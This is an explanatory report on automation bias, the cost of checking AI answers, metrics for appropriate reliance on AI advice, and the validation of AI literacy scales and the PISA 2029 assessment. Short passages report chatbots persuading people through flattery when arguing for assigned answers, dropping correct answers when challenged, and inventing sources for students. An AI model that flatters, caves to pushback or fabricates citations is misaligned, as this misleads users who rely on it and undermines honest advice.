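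People may give too little weight to evidence of an error even when it is in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong, even though they could see the image that contradicted it. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

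People who know that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including practice in evaluating AI output. Half could consult correct ChatGPT recommendations, and their diagnostic scores averaged 84.9%. The other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and their scores averaged 73.3%. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

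A long-standing explanation of automation bias is limited attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Time pressure would have much the same effect. For example, a translator filing her tax return an hour before the deadline might not check an AI's answer about one box because she still has others to fill in.

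Chatbots can also talk people out of their doubts. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion, though this finding comes from an analysis of transcripts, not a controlled comparison. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident of their own answer. Subject knowledge may therefore matter most when a chatbot argues for an answer, because people without it have little basis for rejecting a well-argued falsehood.

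### Choosing a check and acting on it

A user who doubts an answer can draw on their own knowledge, redo a calculation, consult an outside source or ask the AI again. Using their own knowledge takes the least effort, but people often ask because they lack that knowledge, and what they have may fade if they stop using it. Recalculation is reliable for sums, unit conversions and code the user can run. The translator could confirm that the chatbot added up her expenses correctly, but she could not use arithmetic to check whether the law allows the deduction.

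For that she needs an outside source, and she has to judge whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether those sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in some cases the physician had been right at first and the AI was wrong. When none of the citations seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one citation seemed to support it, they kept their correct answer in only eight of 23.

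The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, someone who checks an answer by reading a passage the AI selected is relying partly on the AI. If the chatbot links the translator to a genuine page about deductions for vehicles, she may find a sentence that seems to answer her question. Looking up the rule for computers herself would take longer but be a better check.

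Many people check an output by asking the same model again. Of the comments from Shoufan and Esmaeil's students that described some form of verification, 70% concerned outside sources or tests and 30% concerned the model itself. Students repeated the question, asked the model for a source, or asked how confident it was. But whatever caused the first error is likely to affect the second answer too.

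Asking a chatbot the same question more than once can reveal an error, as when a model gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but getting the same answer again provides little reassurance. Suppose a chatbot gets 4% of questions wrong, repeats the same wrong answer 75% of the time, and repeats a right answer 95% of the time. If the second answer differs from the first, the chance that the first was wrong rises from 4% to about 17%. If the answers match, the chance falls only to about 3.2%.

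The other ways of asking again also have problems. Several of the students had asked for sources and received invented ones. Challenging a correct answer can make a chatbot abandon it, as happened with the climate questions in the UNESCO-backed study. A different company's model is not a fully independent check, since it may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

After the check, the user still has to act on the result. The physicians in Chanda's study were initially wrong in 171 cases where the AI was right, and in 61 of them they kept their wrong answer even though the correct one was on the screen. This is under-reliance. If the translator learns that the deduction exists but has a price limit, she can correct the answer and claim the part the rule allows.

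### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when

chance of error × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose checking the chatbot's answer on the tax authority's website would take the translator 15 minutes, which she values at $6, and would catch 80% of errors. The possible loss from an error is $500. If the chatbot is wrong about 2% of such questions, the expected benefit of checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, so she should check. If it is wrong about 0.5% of them, the expected benefit is $2, so she should not. The break-even error rate is 1.5%.

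To decide whether to check an answer, she should use the error rate for that kind of question. Suppose she asks 1,000 questions with the same stakes, 900 on routine matters with an error rate of 0.5% and 100 on unusual deductions with an error rate of 8%. The average error rate is 1.25%. At that rate, a check costs $6 and brings an expected benefit of $5, so if she knows only the average, she will check nothing. But a check on an unusual deduction brings an expected benefit of $32, so she gives up a net $26 on each of the 100, or $2,600 in total.

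*Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* cites a test in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, correctly answered 80% of questions about guidelines on high blood pressure, but only 36% when the underlying evidence was weaker. These figures are out of date for current models, so users would have to relearn such differences as models change.

People are slow to learn from experience whether an AI is reliable. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who learned the right answer after every conversation followed a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they could not tell the two apart, and the wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the accurate one. Five conversations were enough to expose an AI that was always wrong, but real chatbots are usually right, so their errors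 take more checks to find. If 2% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, the translator could check 100 of them, catch every error they contained, and still have a 13% chance of finding none. At an error rate of 0.5%, that chance would be 61%. The checks would cost her $600, and she still might not know whether the error rate was above or below her break-even point. She is better off relying on published tests of how AI performs on tax questions, if good ones exist.

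The rule also allows partial checks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models checking as a matter of degree. A quick look catches the obvious errors, and each deeper layer, such as redoing the work or consulting an expert, costs more. At an error rate of 0.5%, a full check isn't worth its cost to the translator, but a glance that costs 50 cents and catches 30% of errors would still be worth 75 cents.

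AI reviewers don't follow the rule exactly either. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a Claude model that reviewed financial briefs drafted by another AI. Each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worth the time when the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but it used partial checks too little. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, and people are seldom told the error rate.

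Some kinds of work also take much more effort to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated companies, argues that this effort limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. A clerk can check a date that an AI copied from a contract against the original in seconds, so the tool saves time even if the clerk checks every date. Checking an AI's opinion on whether the contract is a good deal takes nearly as long as forming one from scratch.

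The rule leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads someone to throw out a right answer. These can be harmful if the check is unreliable. The rule also assumes that the person responsible for checking bears the loss from a missed error, but if a recruiter skips a check and an applicant is wrongly rejected, the applicant bears the loss.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The calculation so far uses a fixed catch rate of 80%, whatever the error rate. In practice, people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that in tasks such as finding abnormal blood cells, people drift towards answering "normal" when most cells are normal, and so miss more of the abnormal ones. Someone who has read 200 correct AI answers in a row has good reason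 to expect the next one to be correct, and will tend to read it less critically.

People become alert again after an AI visibly fails, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained silent defects, which are errors that give no outward sign. When a task with a silent defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The result is only suggestive because there were so few cases. Participants also often reported high confidence after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's outcomes did not correct this overconfidence. Knowing more about AI may not protect people from it.

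This can lower the value of the translator's check. At an error rate of 2%, her check was worth $8 because it caught 80% of errors. If months of good answers have made her careless and she now catches only half, the same check is worth $5, less than the $6 it costs. She could reasonably stop checking, although the chatbot is no more accurate than before.

As AI systems make fewer errors, users get less practice at noticing them and fewer reminders that they occur. A checking routine that doesn't depend on alertness may hold up better. The translator could decide in advance to look up every tax rule that affects more than a few hundred dollars, whether or not she doubts the answer.

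### Errors that only an expert can catch

People can spot some errors without training. In one of Bean's transcripts, the model advised a participant in the UK to call part of an American phone number and then Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. Anyone living in the UK could see that something was wrong. Laypeople can also catch a sum that doesn't add up, a reference that doesn't exist or advice that ignores something they said earlier. In each case, they can compare the answer with a fact they already know or can easily look up and understand.

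Another error in the same study was much more dangerous and almost impossible for the user to see. Two participants sent the model very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Rest in the dark is plausible advice for a bad headache, and the second participant never saw the first one's reply. To notice the error, the second participant would have needed to know which symptoms distinguish a bleed from a migraine. Omissions are also hard to notice, because a user has to know what a good answer would have included.

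Laypeople's ratings of medical answers do little to reveal such errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians' scores for accuracy and potential harm differed clearly between chatbots, but the laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably. The sample was tiny, but a much larger study had a similar result. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used a chatbot to prepare for medical appointments, and their ratings did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings. The researchers take this to mean that the two groups judge different qualities. Patients can tell whether an explanation was clear and useful, but their satisfaction is a poor guide to whether it was medically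 sound.

For errors of this kind, the useful skill is recognising that one can't do the check oneself. The choice is then to pay an expert, which is expensive, or do without the answer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI keeps making work cheaper to produce while scarce expertise makes it more expensive to verify, which pushes organisations to use the output unchecked. Individuals face the same trade-off. Suppose an accountant charges the translator $60 and would catch 95% of errors. If 2% of answers are wrong, the advice is worth $9.50 when $500 is at stake, so she should not buy it. For a question about selling a house, with $10,000 at stake, the advice is worth $190, which is more than the fee.

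## How appropriate reliance on AI is measured

To test whether people accept the right AI answers, researchers run experiments on tasks whose answers the researchers already know. This is hard to tell in everyday life because nobody records which AI answers were right. The researchers show participants AI advice that is sometimes wrong and record what each person does with it. For example, a participant might see a photograph of a bird that an AI has labelled a sparrow, and then choose a species.

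### Four outcomes and three rates

Each decision about an output has one of four outcomes.

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers count the outcomes and turn them into rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

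appropriate reliance rate = (right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected) ÷ all outputs

The over-reliance rate is the "acceptance rate of wrong outputs" in the formula for accepted errors. If a task has only two possible answers, such as genuine or fake, anyone who rejects wrong advice must give the right answer, so the appropriate reliance rate is the share of answers the person gets right. With more than two options, the two measures can differ, because someone who rejects the wrong answer "sparrow" may still choose another wrong bird.

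Suppose an AI returns 100 outputs, 75 right and 25 wrong, and three people each decide which to accept.

| User | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | Appropriate reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| B | 65 | 10 | 40% | 13% | 80% |
| C | 55 | 5 | 20% | 27% | 75% |

A and C tie, although A accepts every output and C rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones. C also rejects 20 correct outputs, which cancels the points it gains.

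The number of outputs a person accepts doesn't show whether their reliance is appropriate either. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider a person who accepts 70% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time. The person's final decisions could be anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which recommendations they accept. Someone who chose at random would average 58%. Similarly, B accepts 75 outputs, and a random choice of 75 would score 62.5% on average, so B's 80% reflects some ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

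The ranking also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If each user's over-reliance and under-reliance rates stay the same, their scores change as follows.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 77% |
| 25% | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| 4% | 96% | 86% | 74% |

C scores highest when more than 40% of outputs are wrong, B when between about 18% and 40% are wrong, and A when fewer are. An experimenter could therefore put A, who checks nothing, in first or last place by choosing how many errors to include. If 40 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, A would accept all 40 and C only eight, but C would also reject 256 correct outputs. Whether C's caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the score doesn't measure.

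### Separating judgment from readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people tell signal from noise, separates how well people judge outputs from how readily they accept them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it using two rates, H and F. H is the share of right outputs that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs they accept.

The theory assumes that each output gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right. Right outputs make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones look convincing and some right ones look doubtful. The person accepts any output whose impression passes a certain threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from right and wrong outputs form two bell curves of equal width, and two formulas describe the person:

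sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes sensitivity, d′, as the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A person with a d′ of zero cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. A person with a negative c accepts outputs readily, and one with a positive c tends to reject them.

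B accepts 87% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.36 and a threshold (c) of −0.43. C accepts 73% and 20%, for a d′ of 1.46 and a c of 0.11. C is slightly better than B at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and scores lower only because C's threshold is stricter. If each kept their own sensitivity but used the best threshold for these 100 outputs, C would score about 82% and B about 81%.

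The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what they cost. If right decisions bring no extra reward, a person should accept an output when

likelihood ratio > (share wrong ÷ share right) × (cost of accepting a wrong output ÷ cost of rejecting a right one)

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often right outputs make that impression than wrong ones do. When 25% of outputs are wrong and both mistakes cost the same, the right-hand side is one third, so C should accept even some outputs that look more like errors than like right answers. If accepting a wrong output costs three times as much, it rises to 1 and the best threshold is neutral, which is close to the one C already has. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

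*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's payoffs with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It similarly splits the shortfall into the loss from relying on AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. By the same logic, C loses about seven points to a poorly placed threshold and another 18 to imperfect judgment.

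The formulas don't work for user A, because both of A's rates are 100% and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half to the number of outputs accepted and one to the number shown, separately for right and wrong outputs. A showed no ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but the correction gives A a d′ of 0.41, only because there were three times as many right outputs as wrong ones. A small positive d′ from someone who accepts nearly everything is therefore weak evidence of judgment.

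### Higher scores without better judgment

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with used-car prices, shows why the separation matters. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, none of them professional car dealers, to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the right answers. Participants received advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers selected the listings so that GPT-5.1's advice was wrong on exactly four.

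One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, with a short explanation for each verdict. The appropriate reliance rate was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. It was 63.1% in a third group, which saw the separate verdicts but no explanation, and 63.9% in a fourth, which saw an explanation but not the separate verdicts.

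| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Appropriate reliance rate | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

People who saw more information accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Because three quarters of the advice was right, accepting more right advice added 7.2 points to the score, while accepting more wrong advice took away only 2.1, for a net gain of 5.1 points. If three quarters of the advice had been wrong, the same change would have lowered the score by 3.9 points. Sensitivity, or how well people told right advice from wrong, barely changed when calculated here from the groups' overall rates, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A course that merely persuaded people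 to trust AI more could produce the same rise in scores.

The researchers found no sign that the extra information made people better at catching errors, and no firm evidence that it made them worse. Each participant saw only four pieces of wrong advice, and the four groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree in how they handled it.

Agreement between the two separate verdicts seems to have persuaded people. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Yet the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so it was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were much like two answers from the same chatbot.

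All four groups would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had accepted all the advice. Participants rejected advice in 30.5% of cases, and in more than two thirds of those cases the advice was right. Accepting more advice did help people on this task, but it shouldn't count as evidence that they judged the advice better.

### Recording the answer before the advice

None of these rates shows whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A person who already thinks a hotel review is genuine may seem to accept the AI's advice when it agrees, but would have given the same answer without it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a two-step design in which participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer.

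Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because such cases can't reveal whom the person relied on. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice after a wrong first answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

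Suppose a person judges 100 hotel reviews, and the AI is right about 75. The person's first answer and the AI's answer are both right on 55 reviews and both wrong on 15, and these 70 are not counted. On another 20, the AI is right and the person is wrong. The person switches to the AI's answer on 12, so relative AI reliance is 60%. On the last 10, the person is right and the AI is wrong. The person keeps the right answer on 7, so relative self-reliance is 70%.

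Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Some saw only the AI's verdict, and others also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase. Relative self-reliance did not change significantly, going from 71.9% to 69.5%. The researchers conclude that the highlights reduced under-reliance without simply making people accept more advice.

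They also read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which is doubtful. People kept 71.9% of their right answers against wrong advice and switched to the wrong answer in the other 28.1% of cases. Without highlights, they switched to right advice only slightly more often, in 29.6% of cases. High self-reliance can mean that people seldom change their minds, so it helps to compare how often they switch to right and to wrong advice.

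*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that reporting only one ratio can make an explanation style look better than it is. Explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed influential features, but they also led to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's has drawbacks too. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't begin with people answering unaided, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule often has no earlier answer to defend, so an experiment that asks for one may understate how easily a wrong answer from the chatbot would persuade them.

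For some datasets, *Beyond AI advice* instead estimates acceptance by comparing people who received advice with people who did not. If 60% of unaided people answer a question correctly and 80% do so after correct advice, the advice has produced 20 points of a possible 40-point improvement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. This method avoids anchoring people to a first guess, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

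### One behaviour, several labels

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) noted that researchers had not defined appropriate reliance well, and they still disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, an April 2026 review of 22 experiments, found three views in use, which can label the same behaviour quite differently. Ten studies took what it calls the traditional view, comparing the final answer with the advice. Ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a "dominance" view, based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

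| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
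| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

A person who takes good advice after a mistake thus shows either appropriate reliance or a kind of over-reliance, depending on the definition. The definition also changes the measured rate. The person with the 100 hotel reviews ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 18 of 25 cases, an over-reliance rate of 72%. But that person switched from a right answer to a wrong one in three of the ten cases where that could happen, which is 30%. The review also lists a formula that divides those three cases by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 10%. Readers who compare over-reliance rates across studies therefore have to check what the researchers divided by.

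Other common measures describe behaviour but not whether it was appropriate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. The hotel-review judge has an agreement fraction of 85% and a switch fraction of 50%, but those figures would be the same if all 15 switches had been mistakes. Accuracy after initial disagreement does account for correctness, and the judge's is 19 out of 30, or 63%.

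Some definitions concern overall results instead of single cases. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. B meets that standard with 80%, while A and C only match the AI's 75%. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating over-reliance as accepting a larger share of outputs than the AI gets right, and under-reliance as accepting a smaller share. By this definition, A over-relies, C under-relies, and B does neither, despite accepting ten wrong outputs.

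The disagreement is partly about the purpose of reliance. Schemmer and colleagues cite an older view that if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50% of the time, always following the machine is appropriate because it gives the best results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* treats this as mere compliance. The older view is reasonable for someone who only wants correct answers. It is much less suitable for judging a person whose job is to catch the machine's errors, since someone who accepts every output will catch none of them.

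### From the laboratory to everyday use

Many studies also ask people how much they trust an AI, which is easier than observing their behavior but a poor substitute for it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how far they agreed with the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues found that people who saw highlights switched to correct advice more often, but their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for people who saw none. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) measures "intended reliance", which is how willing people say they are to rely on a system in later tasks. That may help predict whether they will use it again, but it can't show whether they would reject a wrong answer.

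Even studies of behaviour use artificial conditions. Lay people or online crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in the April 2026 review, and seven experiments simulated the AI. Participants often had no special knowledge of the task and little to lose from a mistake, so the results may not apply to doctors or accountants at work.

Experiments also include far more errors than people see in most everyday use. The advice was wrong in a quarter of cases in the used-car experiment and in half of cases in the hotel-review experiment. The hotel-review AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers deliberately selected more of its errors. Including more errors keeps experiments practical, because at an error rate of 1%, a participant would need to see 400 outputs to find four errors on average. But people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so catch rates are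 probably higher in the laboratory than in everyday use. The overall score can mislead in the other direction, because a user who accepts everything scores very well when errors are rare.

Nearly all these measures also assume that an output is either right or wrong. For numerical estimates, researchers can instead use the weight of advice, which is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. If a buyer values a car at €10,000, sees an AI estimate of €12,000 and settles on €11,500, the weight of advice is 0.75. Judging whether that much reliance was appropriate still requires knowing what the car is worth.

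Personal and moral advice is harder to score because it may have no single correct answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes. A person who asks a chatbot whether to move closer to an ageing parent can rely too much on its advice, but there is no answer key to show when this happens.

Reliance on longer factual answers is easier to measure if researchers score each statement separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes tests in which people correct the unsupported statements in a text and leave the true ones alone. A page with ten statements then gives researchers ten decisions to score instead of one. These tests still don't show whether people notice omissions, because an omission leaves no false statement to reject.

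## How AI literacy is measured and whether scores predict good judgment

Schools and employers that want to know who can judge AI outputs usually give people a questionnaire or a quiz instead of running experiments on reliance, which take time and need outputs already sorted into right and wrong. This is reasonable if people who score well also accept fewer wrong outputs, but researchers have tested that much less often than whether answers to the items on a scale correlate with one another.

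### Self-ratings, knowledge tests and tasks

On a self-report scale, people rate their own AI literacy. A typical item might be "I can tell when an AI's answer needs checking", with seven possible responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) covers using, understanding, detecting and creating AI, AI ethics, and people's confidence in their own abilities. According to *Beyond Tool Adoption* (2026), the Scale for the Assessment of Non-Experts' AI Literacy (SNAIL) has 31 items on technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical application. A 2024 review by Lintner, cited in *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of them self-report.

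A knowledge test has right and wrong answers. A typical question might ask why a chatbot sometimes cites a study that doesn't exist and offer four explanations to choose from. Hornberger and colleagues published a test for university students in 2023. The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), from 2025, has 20 multiple-choice questions, and its developers tried it on 355 students. AICOS, a test for adults, has 51 questions. Its 12-question version comes with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8.

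In tasks with real outputs, people work with what an AI returns, for example by checking a chatbot's summary of a report and marking every statement that the report doesn't support. These tasks come closest to everyday checking, but few exist as standard tests. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* notes that commercial coding assessments now let candidates use an AI assistant, but reports finding no published validation of them. It also explains that a quiz is a weak substitute because someone can know that models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in their own work under time pressure.

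### How researchers validate a scale

Experts first judge whether the items of a new scale cover the subject. Researchers then give the scale to a few hundred people and check whether the items hang together, usually with a figure called Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form,

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Alpha is 0 for unrelated items and 1 for perfectly consistent ones, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. By Verí's account, GLAT reached 0.80, AICOS 0.83 and its short version 0.71.

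A long scale can have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly related. Twenty items with an average correlation of 0.17 are enough for an alpha of 0.80. Alpha also can't show whether people's answers are true. Someone with a high opinion of their own skills will agree with both "I use AI well" and "I judge AI well", and the two answers will be consistent even if both are wrong.

Some people agree with almost any statement. Designers try to catch this with reverse-worded items, such as "I often can't tell whether an AI's answer is right", and flip those scores before adding up the total. In a hypothetical eight-item scale, the only reverse-worded item correlates at just 0.19 with the total of the other seven.

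Two explanations are likely. People may have agreed with the statements without reading them closely, in which case the other seven scores are too high. Or the item may measure something else, because a well-informed person has good reason to agree that AI errors are hard to spot.

Alpha would hardly reveal the fault. If the other seven items correlated with one another at 0.5, alpha for all eight would still be about 0.85. Dropping the eighth would raise it to 0.88, so the scale would appear more reliable without the only item that could detect careless agreement.

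Researchers also check whether the parts of a scale measure different things. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave SNAIL to two groups of about 245 people. Scores for critical appraisal and practical application correlated at 0.81 in one group and 0.83 in the other. People who felt more able to use AI also tended to feel more able to appraise it critically, so a separate score for critical appraisal adds little.

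A scale should also agree with other measures of the same thing. AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another knowledge test, but at only 0.04 with MAILS self-ratings. Verí pooled three studies that compared self-rated and tested AI literacy in a total of 2,765 people, and found an average correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16). At that correlation, someone who rates their own literacy above average has about a 52% chance of scoring above average on the test, compared with 50% if ratings and scores were unrelated.

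All three studies used MAILS and came from one research programme, so other questionnaires may do better. In a study of 288 teachers, correlations between parts of a self-rating and parts of a test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. These low correlations don't prove that people misjudge their own skill, because an office worker may be right to claim skill with a chatbot and still fail a question about training data.

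Two self-reports correlate much more strongly. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) compared students' self-rated AI literacy with their own reports of using AI strategically. It found correlations of 0.51 to 0.61 and presented them as support for its new scale. But the same students filled in both questionnaires, so anyone inclined to describe themselves favourably would have scored high on both.

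The most useful test of an AI literacy measure is whether its scores predict behaviour. GLAT scores predicted performance on generative AI tasks better than self-rated ChatGPT skill did, although the comparison involved only 83 people. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a classroom study, found that self-ratings predicted neither students' behaviour nor their results. Self-reports may predict behaviour better when people describe their habits instead of their ability. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item scale on verification, motivation and reflection in six studies with 1,341 people. People with higher scores checked more often and in more ways, and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool.

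Few if any of the scales in Lintner's review had evidence on measurement error, which is how much a person's score varies by chance. Without that evidence, an employer who sees a score rise by two points after a course can't tell whether the employee learned anything. Evidence that a scale works equally well across cultures was just as scarce.

### The PISA assessment planned for 2029

PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds, will include Media and AI Literacy (MAIL) in its 2029 round. According to Media and Learning's *OECD releases first draft of the PISA 2029 MAIL Assessment Framework*, the aim is to provide internationally comparable evidence on whether students can engage critically and responsibly with media platforms and AI.

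According to Piacentini's *Shaping Future Success* (2025), each student taking MAIL will spend an hour on a series of tasks and then answer a brief survey about their experiences and perceptions of AI. In the tasks, students will judge the credibility, bias and purpose of digital content made by people or AI, and will create and collaborate with AI. In one possible task, "flag the AI", students would pick out media that AI had created or manipulated and explain their choices. MAIL will not cover training data and design decisions in depth, because they are harder to assess on a large scale.

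Asking students to identify AI-made content is a poor test of whether they can judge an output. An AI-written paragraph may be accurate and a genuine photograph may have a false caption, so knowing the source isn't enough to decide whether to believe something. A student who rejects everything that looks AI-made could identify all of it correctly and still reject many right answers. The task will also become harder as AI-made media improve, so scores could fall even if students' judgment stays the same.

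The explanations should reveal more than the flags, but they are harder to score. A student might correctly flag an image because of an impossible shadow, or because "it just looks fake". Markers would have to score these answers consistently across languages, and Piacentini does not explain how they will do so.

Arguably, 2029 is too early for MAIL. The final AILit Framework, whose aims MAIL partly shares, appeared only in June 2026, so many students will have had few lessons based on it. A low score could then mean either that a country's lessons failed or that they had barely begun. The AI systems that students use in 2029 may also differ greatly from those the designers had in mind.

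On the other hand, Media and Learning points out that many countries are already paying for literacy programmes without knowing how well they work. Waiting for the technology to settle could mean never testing at all. A first round of testing would provide a useful baseline, but ranking countries by their scores would require much better evidence that the tasks are equally difficult in every language.

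### What scores predict

In a 2026 journal article, Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people know how well they are doing when they use AI. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT-4o beside each problem, and required them to prompt it at least once. On average, participants answered 13.0 problems correctly but thought they had answered 16.5 correctly.

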